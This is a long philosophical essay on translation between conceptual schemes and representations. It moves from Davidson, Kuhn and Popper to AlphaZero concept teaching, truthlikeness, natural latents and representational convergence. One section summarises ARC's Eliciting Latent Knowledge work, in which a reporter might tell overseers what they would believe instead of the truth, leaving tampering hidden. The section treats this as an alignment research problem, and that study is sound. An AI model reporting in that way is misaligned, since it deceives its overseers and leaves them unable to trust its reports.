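Interpreting someone charitably does not show that their frame is true. As Davidson admits, an interpreter matches a speaker's sentences to conditions that hold "in our own opinion", so successful interpretation shows only that the two people agree. If the officer and the worker both believed that last Tuesday's alarm was a drill, they would understand each other even if it had been a real fire. Davidson thinks that they could not both be wrong about nearly everything, but they could still share many mistakes.

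He argues that if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either, so he does not conclude that everybody shares one scheme. He accepts that the truth of a sentence is relative to its language, but adds that this "is as objective as can be."

### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's position limits reality to what people like us could conceive. In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Edward (2009) explains that Nagel's reply begins with people who have a permanent mental age of nine and will never conceive of some things that we can. There might also be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those of such people, and they might know truths that we could never grasp.

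Suppose a philosopher with a permanent mental age of nine worked through Davidson's argument. She would conclude that every truth could be translated into her language, and she would be wrong, because many truths of calculus could not be. The argument does not depend on how intelligent its users are, so if it fails for her, we need a reason to think it works for us. She could still understand the idea that some truths will always be beyond her. Her concept of truth would therefore cover more than she could translate, which contradicts the fourth step.

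Edward thinks that Nagel explains why Davidson's conclusion is counterintuitive but does not answer the arguments for it. Davidson could also point out that we recognise the difference between ourselves and the nine-year-olds because we can talk to them about many other things. If we met Nagel's superior beings, we would need to understand some of what they said before we could tell that they were speaking at all. So Nagel's case counts against the claim that we could translate every truth into our language, but it does not show that we could recognise a language if we could translate none of it.

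Edward argues that someone can have the concepts needed to state a truth and still be unable to understand it. Edward gives the example of a child who knows the rules of chess, watches a player resign, and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child has every concept in the explanation, such as "king" and "move", but can't follow it and never will. Edward uses this example to defend Davidson, arguing that even if our concepts could express every truth, there might be some truths we could not understand, so Davidson need not think that reality is limited to what we can conceive.

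### One-way translation and learning a language

Davidson says he will "neglect possible asymmetries" in failures of translation, but translation may well work in only one direction. An adult can say anything that a nine-year-old can say, but not the reverse. The office worker can translate her colleague's "alarm" as "drill or fire", but he has no word or phrase for "drill". Their languages are not intertranslatable, so by Davidson's definition they have different schemes. Yet she can easily understand his claims and judge whether they are true. A difference in schemes may therefore prevent only one of two people from judging the other.

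This does not help with Aristotle and Newton, because neither vocabulary contains the other. Kuhn later answered that a historian of science learns Aristotle's language rather than translating it. He argued that she has to keep the old terms separate from the new ones, because two kinds in the same classification cannot share members unless one includes the other, as "mammal" includes "dog". Ptolemy's "planet" and Copernicus's "planet" cannot belong to the same classification, because both include Mars, but only Ptolemy's includes the sun and only Copernicus's includes the earth.

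Davidson remarked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing old science in modern language, which suggests that modern language is adequate for the task. Kuhn could reply that explaining a word is different from translating it. English speakers can learn the concept of *kinesis* from a paragraph and then use it to read Aristotle, but they could not replace the word with that paragraph wherever it occurs. If so, people can understand a language that they cannot translate, and Davidson's argument does not show that untranslatable schemes are unintelligible. Davidson could answer that English with *kinesis* added is still our language. His claim would then be that we could learn to state any truth, which Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds makes doubtful.

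A bilingual observer can also test claims made in either vocabulary. She can work out where Ptolemy's theory places Mars on a given night and then look at the sky. Ptolemy could have made the same observation and would have recognised it as evidence.

Kuhn nevertheless denied that science gets closer to the truth. He thought that the choice of a scientific vocabulary was a convention with only a practical justification, and that there was no shared measure for judging whether our assertions are closer to the truth than Aristotle's. His claim about vocabularies is close to Carnap's view of frameworks and is plausible, since vocabularies are neither true nor false. But it does not support his claim about assertions, which are true or false. For example, some of Ptolemy's assertions about the position of Mars were false.

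### Popper on discussion without a shared framework

Karl Popper's "myth of the framework" is the belief that people can have a rational discussion only if they share a framework of basic assumptions. In *The Myth of the Framework* (1994), he accepts that a discussion is harder when the participants' frameworks are far apart, but argues that they may learn more from it. People who agree about nearly everything are less likely to make each other notice an assumption.

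Davidson's claim that meaningful disagreement depends on a foundation of agreement is compatible with this, because the agreement he needs can be about ordinary things such as boats, snow and whether a ball is on the ground. Galileo and Bellarmine agreed about many such things, and two people can do so without sharing basic assumptions about physics or religion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Popper's book as an example of confusing testability with falsifiability. Feyerabend denied that a rival theory's predictions could formally contradict those of an established theory, but he thought scientists could test the two against each other, as they did with Brownian motion. He and Popper therefore agreed that people with very different theories can learn from each other, but disagreed about the logic of how this happens.

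### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Aristotle and Newton both had human bodies and grew up among other people. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

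AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that it corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones, and solved this problem to find a vector v:

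minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of an inferior one. The concept must therefore be at least as strongly present at each step of the preferred continuation as at the same step of the inferior one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, tends to make most of them zero, which keeps the concept simple.

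This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two stages. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero. This version chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

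The second stage tested for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test measures how AlphaZero's network represents the positions that people reach, not what people think about them. A grandmaster might have an idea that the network does not represent when it processes human games.

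The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
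|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, so that Black advances a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". He had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching, and solved two of four afterwards.

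*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a failure. The concept was to value space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected its move in a later puzzle because the opponent could try to keep an extra pawn.

The design limits what we can conclude from the scores. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants, and they acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. They also suggest that the teaching may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although they think such strong players are less susceptible to priming. The paper describes no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games between the two tests, which would have helped to separate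 priming from learning a particular concept. The scoring also counted AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, so a grandmaster who found an equally good or better move would have got no credit. AlphaZero's strength makes its moves good evidence of what is best, but the final standard in chess is what happens on the board, which is the same for both players.

Even with these limits, the study is a counterexample to the idea that people can't understand a concept first developed by a machine. After studying the continuations, the grandmasters could see why AlphaZero's plans were good. They learned the concepts without a translation, because the researchers had no written description of them and taught entirely by example. This is closer to Kuhn's account of learning a language than to Davidson's account of translating one.

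But the learning also depended on a large shared background, as Davidson would expect. The grandmasters and AlphaZero played by the same rules. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues had already recovered many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, even though nobody had trained it to play or think like a person.

It is less clear that the grandmasters learned new concepts in the sense of new distinctions. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, and Schut and colleagues say AlphaZero was new in how it combined such ideas. They speculate that it differs from people partly in how much importance it gives to things like material. If so, much of the difference was in how AlphaZero ranked considerations by relevance rather than in its vocabulary, and a grandmaster could describe its plan in ordinary chess terms but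 find it "not natural".

The study can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people could never learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Some of the rejected candidates may have been useless or specific to a single position, but others may have been useful and too hard to teach. AlphaZero may also play some moves because it calculates more than a person can. In that case, a grandmaster would be like Edward's child, who has every concept needed for the explanation and still cannot follow it.

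## What survives translation from one representation to another

The grandmasters learned AlphaZero's plans from examples, without a translation. In other cases people can translate exactly between two vocabularies, so a claim that is false in one is also false in the other. But a judgement about how close the claim is to the truth may change in translation.

### The weather in two vocabularies

The solar system has eight planets. Someone who thinks it has nine is wrong, but seems less wrong than someone who thinks it has nine billion. Popper needed comparisons like this because he thought science could make progress even if all its theories were false. By his definition, a theory gets closer to the truth if it gains true consequences without gaining false ones, or loses false ones without losing true ones. Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that this definition fails,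 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains. Suppose someone adds a new truth to a false theory. The theory now also implies "this truth and that falsehood" for each of its old falsehoods, and each combination is a new false consequence. So by Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another.

Tichý proposed measuring a theory's closeness to the truth by counting its errors. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. According to theory A it is cold, rainy and windy, and according to theory B it is cold, dry and still. A has one error and B has three, so A is closer to the truth.

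Miller objected that the count depends on the choice of words. In his example, weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Someone can then describe the same weather by saying whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan, and whether it is Arizonan.

| | Hot | Rainy | Windy | Minnesotan | Arizonan | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
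|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Theory A | no | yes | yes | no | no | 1 | 3 |
| Theory B | no | no | no | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |

B is right that the weather is Minnesotan because it is wrong about both heat and rain, and the two errors cancel out. In the new vocabulary, B is closer to the truth than A.

A person who grew up with the words "hot" and "Minnesotan" could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and call it an artificial compound, so it doesn't help to object that "Minnesotan" is an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy".

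Both vocabularies divide the possible kinds of weather into the same eight cells. Their speakers therefore agree on which cell is the actual one and that theories A and B are both false. They disagree only about which theory is nearer the truth, because counting errors requires choosing which yes-or-no questions are basic, and the division into cells does not determine that choice.

### Are some properties more natural than others?

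One reply is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" name real features of the world and "Minnesotan" does not, since a hot, rainy day and a cool, dry one both count as Minnesotan but have little in common. The philosopher David Armstrong left it to developed science to discover which properties are genuine. But science may favor properties such as mass, in which case neither set of weather terms would qualify.

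The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further objection, that we could no longer estimate closeness to the truth without first knowing which properties are the natural ones. Suppose we know only that it is raining, and we compare theory A with a rival that differs only in predicting dry weather. If "rainy" is a basic term, A has one error fewer, whatever the rest of the weather. If "Minnesotan" is basic instead, A is closer on a cold day and its rival is closer on a hot one, so we can't determine which is closer from knowing only that it is raining.

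A defender could answer that there may be evidence about which properties are natural. The encyclopedia suggests checking whether they take part in genuine causal relations. Rain fills gutters on hot and cold days, but it is hard to think of anything that Minnesotan weather causes as such. This seems a good reason to prefer the ordinary words for weather, though the test would be harder to apply to rival sets of terms in an unfinished science.

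In 1978 Tichý replied differently, by denying that the two vocabularies are translations of each other. The truth and theory A differ in one respect in the ordinary vocabulary and in all three in the new one. If a possibility's identity includes its distance from other possibilities, the two vocabularies describe different possibilities. This avoids the contradiction but creates serious difficulties. Tichý has to hold that "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" express different things, although they are true on exactly the same days, and likewise for the two descriptions of theory A. Two groups of forecasters, each using one of the vocabularies, could also stand in the same street with the same evidence, and one would be close to its truth while the other was far from its own.

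For practical purposes, a simpler way to compare A and B is by what happens to people who act on them. A traveller who believes A packs a coat and an umbrella, and one who believes B packs only the coat. Today both carry a coat they don't need, but only B's believer gets wet, whatever terms we use to describe the weather. The ranking still depends on what people want. A gambler betting on whether heat and rain will go together would win today by believing B and lose by believing A. So a comparison of two false claims can be independent of the observer's vocabulary once someone specifies an aim. That would not have satisfied Popper, who wanted a measure of scientific progress that did not depend on anyone's aims.

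### Claims with no counterpart

Speakers of the two weather vocabularies can define each other's words, but people with different vocabularies often can't. Suppose a farmer records only whether a day is hot and whether it is rainy, and a meteorologist also records whether it is windy. The farmer sorts days into four cells and the meteorologist sorts them into eight, each of which lies wholly inside one of the farmer's. Mathematicians say that the meteorologist's division refines the farmer's. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, write this condition as T₁ = q ∘ T₂, which means that some rule q converts the finer description T₂ into the coarser description T₁.

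Each claim picks out a set of cells, so the farmer's four cells allow 2⁴ = 16 different claims and the meteorologist's eight allow 2⁸ = 256 (counting the claim that is always true and the one that is never true). The meteorologist can translate all 16 of the farmer's claims exactly, but the meteorologist's other 240 claims have no exact counterpart among the farmer's.

The farmer, who can detect heat but not wind, can still judge some of these claims. Once he has been told that "it is hot and windy" implies that it is hot, he can reject the claim on any cold day, though he can never confirm it. He can confirm "it is hot or windy" on a hot day but can never reject it. An observer with a coarser vocabulary than an agent's may therefore be able to show that the agent is wrong without being able to express what the agent believes.

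Suppose a sailor records only heat and wind. Neither the sailor's vocabulary nor the farmer's is finer than the other, and only claims about heat translate exactly between them. Each can make 16 claims, but they share just 4, including the two trivial ones. Both could, however, learn the meteorologist's vocabulary and use it to judge everything either of them says.

### Hidden variables and natural latents

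Agents explain what they observe using hidden variables, or "latents", such as the bias of a die in a model of its rolls. Two agents can make identical predictions using quite different latents. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latents can be translated into another's.

In their set-up, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a latent Λᴬ and Bob with a latent Λᴮ. Three conditions matter:

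- Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: a latent accounts for everything that connects the observations, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. It satisfies redundancy because we can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas. It satisfies mediation because two portions that are far apart have nothing else in common, so once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

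Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that their latents both mediate between those observables. They prove that, under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

1. Alice's latent is natural, so it equals f₁(X₁) and also equals f₂(X₂).
2. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
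3. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary.
4. So once the value of Bob's latent is known, Alice's latent can take only one value.

For the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates. Alice's latent must be a function of whichever he chooses, which is the redundancy condition.

Translation can fail without redundancy. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two neighbouring towns, and the towns have the same weather on three days out of four. Alice believes in a cloud that always brings rain to the northern town and brings rain to the southern town three times out of four. When her cloud is absent, the northern town is dry and the southern town gets rain one day in four. Bob believes the same thing with the towns reversed. They make identical predictions about rain,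 and both clouds mediate. But someone who knows that Bob's cloud is present still can't be sure whether Alice's is. No amount of rain gauge data would show which of them is right, although observing the sky directly might.

No exact natural latent exists in this example, because neither town's weather determines anything about the other's. Exact cases are rare, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result also holds approximately. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. After seeing one batch, she has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a single toss of a fair coin. The coin's bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

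By the theorem, if Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observations, each latent determines the other. The two weather vocabularies also determine each other, so if the combination of hot, rainy and windy is a natural latent for the weather in two parts of a city, the combination of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan is too. Alice and Bob can therefore translate each other's claims and still disagree about which false theory is nearer the truth.

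The theorem also doesn't show that the shared predictions are correct, and it doesn't apply to agents whose predictions differ. Knowing that a translation exists is not enough to find it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

### Ontology identification

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on making AI systems do what people intend, published a report on finding the translation. *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

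The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecast and approve the sequence if the diamond looks safe. But some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. To forecast that picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so the researchers wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

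A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's vocabulary is again coarser than the predictor's, and the person's answer is a simple function of the predictor's variables. It is hard to get the reporter to use that function.

The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people find easy to judge. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, but if the tampering is too good for anyone to notice, the human simulator would wrongly say that the diamond is safe.

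The human simulator in effect reports what is true according to the observer's frame. If that were all there is to truth, it would be a perfectly good reporter, but it is useless here because the diamond is gone. The direct translator is better, but it can also be wrong because the predictor may be wrong.

The report uses "ontology identification" for the special case of the problem in which the machine reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one. An ontology here means the kinds of thing a model contains. A machine might model the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or forecast social trends without representing anybody's beliefs. The report's main concern is messy mismatches, in which much of the machine's reasoning contains nothing a person would recognise as a concept.

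"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes several ways to make training favour the direct translator and gives counterexamples to most of them. One idea was to penalise complicated reporters, because a translator only needs to locate each human concept in the machine's model, while a simulator needs a model of a whole human mind. But a large enough predictor could make translation the more complicated task. Penalising the amount of computation had a similar problem, although the paper suggests that a clever choice of training data might overcome it.

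This work is now five years old. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress towards a solution by the end of 2022, or at least to understand clearly why the problem was hard. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models. It also describes promising early experiments in which AI assistants help people grade answers, which makes the human judge better informed but does not read the machine's variables. The AlphaZero studies came closer to reading them, but the researchers could check their results against the moves of a program that plays by known rules. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any predictor, including one whose answers nobody could check.

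### Do AI models converge on the same representation?

Ontology identification would be easier if different systems tended to develop the same representation. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

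A network converts each input into a long list of numbers, and two inputs are close if their lists are similar. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take a set of images with captions. For each image they find the k images that the vision model places closest to it, and for its caption they find the k captions that the language model places closest. They calculate what fraction of these neighbours match, and average over the whole set. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%.

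Neighbour overlap is a local measure, but others are global, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' complete tables of similarities between inputs. The 2024 study reported convergence on both kinds of measure.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports two flaws in that evidence. Models that represent each input with a longer list of numbers get higher CKA scores by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Both biases raise the scores of large models, which are also the more capable ones.

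To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their images, then repeated the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero point near the top of the range of shuffled scores. In a test with 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

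CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap records only which inputs are related, while CKA is also sensitive to the sizes of the similarities. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* To measure global structure without comparing distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. More capable models agreed more about these links, as they did about neighbours. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match, but this requirement was strict. At the setting they call moderate, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's contribution to about 37% of its full value.

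Shi and colleagues question whether the spanning tree is a global measure. Every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. They also question the correction for depth, which turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into one of −0.85 in one family of language models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, CKA still rose with size after the correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

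Shi and colleagues also examine *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which neighbour overlap collapsed on larger sets of images. Adding images while still comparing only the ten nearest neighbours makes the test stricter, much as it is harder to agree on the ten nearest houses than on the ten nearest towns. Shi and colleagues think this explains at least part of the collapse. They attribute the apparent conflict between the studies to differences in how strict the tests are, since two models can pass a weak test and fail a strict one.

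Other researchers doubt that similarity shows much about what the models have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The trained models were similar mostly in the layers that process the input, and most similar on problems where their reasoning failed. CKA can be high by chance, so the untrained models' score may be due partly to the measure and not only to their shared design. In either case, a high CKA score is poor evidence that two models share an understanding of the world.

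*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity between models does not settle what their representations are about. Suppose two networks both have an internal state that activates during drills and during fires. The state might represent alarms, or it might represent drills and misrepresent fires as drills. Comparing the networks will not show which it represents, because they would match in either case. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses the state when it performs a task.

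*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "already overwhelming" and includes the human brain among the systems that converge, but finds no consensus on what they converge towards. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction from the Platonic hypothesis: if brains also approximate the structure of reality, whatever makes models more like each other should also make them more like brains. Such a match would help people interpret a model's variables in human terms. It would be weaker evidence that the shared representation is accurate, because models that learn from human writing can learn human mistakes from it.

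Most of these tests use images, captions or video, which don't require a model to predict the effects of its own actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) addresses models that do make such predictions, a case it describes as largely unexplored. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. Two agents could agree closely about which pictures look alike and still expect different results from ignoring a fire alarm.

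## Judging another agent's rationality under a different representation

When the office worker stays at her desk while the kitchen burns, an observer can criticise her in three ways. Her belief that it is a drill is false. The belief may also have been unreasonable given what she knew, and staying may have been a poor choice given her own beliefs and aims. People often use "irrational" for all three, although a false belief does not by itself make her irrational.

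### Three verdicts

- False belief: the situation is not as the agent believes.
- Unsupported belief: the agent's evidence did not justify the belief.
- Ill-fitting act: the act did not make sense given the agent's own beliefs and aims.

Evidence-relative rationality means believing and acting as one's own evidence supports. An agent can be rational in this sense and still be wrong, or be right by luck.

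The three verdicts can occur in any combination. In the following cases, the alarm is ringing, there is a fire, and the worker's first priority is to stay unhurt and her second is to finish her email.

| Is her belief true? | Does her evidence support it? | Does her act fit? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She sees flames, believes there is a fire and leaves. |
| Yes | Yes | No | She sees flames, believes there is a fire and goes back for her laptop. |
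| Yes | No | Yes | Her horoscope convinces her that there is a fire, and she leaves. |
| Yes | No | No | Her horoscope convinces her that there is a fire, and she finishes her email. |
| No | Yes | Yes | A manager who has mixed up his dates tells her it is a drill, and she finishes her email. |
| No | Yes | No | The manager tells her it is a drill, and she believes him but jumps out of a window. |
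| No | No | Yes | Smoke fills the room, but she is certain it is a drill and finishes her email. |
| No | No | No | Smoke fills the room, and she is certain it is a drill but jumps out of a window. |

The original case is harder to classify because the worker had noticed a faint smell. Suppose that after three Tuesday drills she should have put the odds at 50 to 1 in favor of another drill over a fire, and that such a smell is ten times as likely in a fire as in a drill. Her odds should then have fallen to 5 to 1. A drill was still much more likely, but nobody who wants to stay unhurt should accept a one-in-six chance of a fire to save ten minutes. If she thought "it's probably a drill", her evidence supported that belief, and her mistake was staying. If she was certain, staying fit her belief, and her mistake was being more confident than her evidence justified. Someone who only watches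 her typing can't tell which mistake she made.

The state of the kitchen determines whether her belief is false, whoever is judging. To reach either of the other verdicts, an observer also has to describe, in his own vocabulary, what she believed, what evidence she had or what she wanted. He also needs a view about what odds she should have started from. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about those odds, as the example of Galileo and Bellarmine showed.

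### Whether there is an agent to judge

Nobody can be irrational unless there is an agent in the first place, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this too depends on choices the observer makes. They start from a common definition, on which a system has agency if a boundary separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals, and it adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To apply the definition, an observer has to make four commitments, which they call a reference frame:

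- Boundary: what belongs to the system. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which an observer could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
- Source of action: which variables to include in a causal model. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be acting, but in some cases one choice of variables reveals an agent and another, equally plausible, does not.
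- Goal: how to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- Adaptation: which changes in behaviour count. A working thermostat adapts in the sense that its output varies with the temperature, but it always responds to the same temperature in the same way, so by a stricter standard it never adapts.

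Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and acknowledge that they give neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of perspective, not of the system, so it could not be an objective feature of anything. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems respond to their current input and have no memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. Class III systems change their own rules through their activity. They think only a Class III system could be an agent, though not every Class III system is one.

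A thermostat is not an agent by this test, but the test still depends on the observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues list classical on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch the heating fully on or off, as an example of Class II. The class seems to depend on whether the person modelling the device gives it an internal state. It also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary, since a thermostat together with the family that keeps reprogramming it would probably be in Class III.

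Still, the objection goes too far. "The thermostat, considered without the boiler, changes its output with the temperature" is equally true for every observer. Once people state their commitments, they can agree on what follows from them. Agency is then relative only in the way that simultaneity is, which doesn't support the claim that truth is relative to a frame.

Abel and colleagues also describe the commitments as arbitrary, which is more than their examples establish. Plausible choices may lead to different conclusions about a thermostat but the same conclusion about an office worker. Some choices are more useful than others. They mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so helps us understand it. Supposing that the worker wants to finish her email helps us predict that she will leave her desk after sending it, but supposing that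 a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity.

### One act, three explanations

Even if everyone agrees that the worker is an agent, her behaviour is not enough to determine what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward function R measures how much the agent values each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. An explanation fits her behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is her policy (what she does in each situation).

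Suppose the worker can stay or leave, and she stays. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for staying | Reward for leaving | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | She takes the action with the highest reward. |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | She takes the action with the lowest reward. |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She stays whatever the rewards are. |

More observation would not settle which explanation is right. If she leaves whenever she sees flames, the rational explanation can assign leaving a reward of 1 in that situation, and the other two can change to match. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, and all three explanations still fit.

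Most people would give a fourth explanation, that she wants to stay unhurt and has mistaken a fire for a drill. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't lead to the fourth explanation either:

1. The complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
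2. Any explanation that fits is enough to work out the worker's behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward function.
3. A short piece of extra code can turn her behaviour into any of the three explanations in the table. For the rational one, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else.
4. So none of the three is much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.
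5. Another short piece of code can reverse both the reward function and the planner of any explanation, and the result still fits.
6. So the usual explanation has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the worker wants to get hurt, always pursues the opposite of what she wants, and has mistaken a fire for a drill.

The amount of extra code these steps require depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the program for the usual explanation is just "0", so they restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra code is short.

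They also conjecture that the usual explanation is much more complex than the three in the table, because a realistic planner would have to specify the exact strength of every human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it, so an explanation has to include many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. If the conjecture is true, an observer who prefers simpler explanations would favour others over the usual one. Even if it is false, simplicity can't distinguish the usual explanation from its mirror image.

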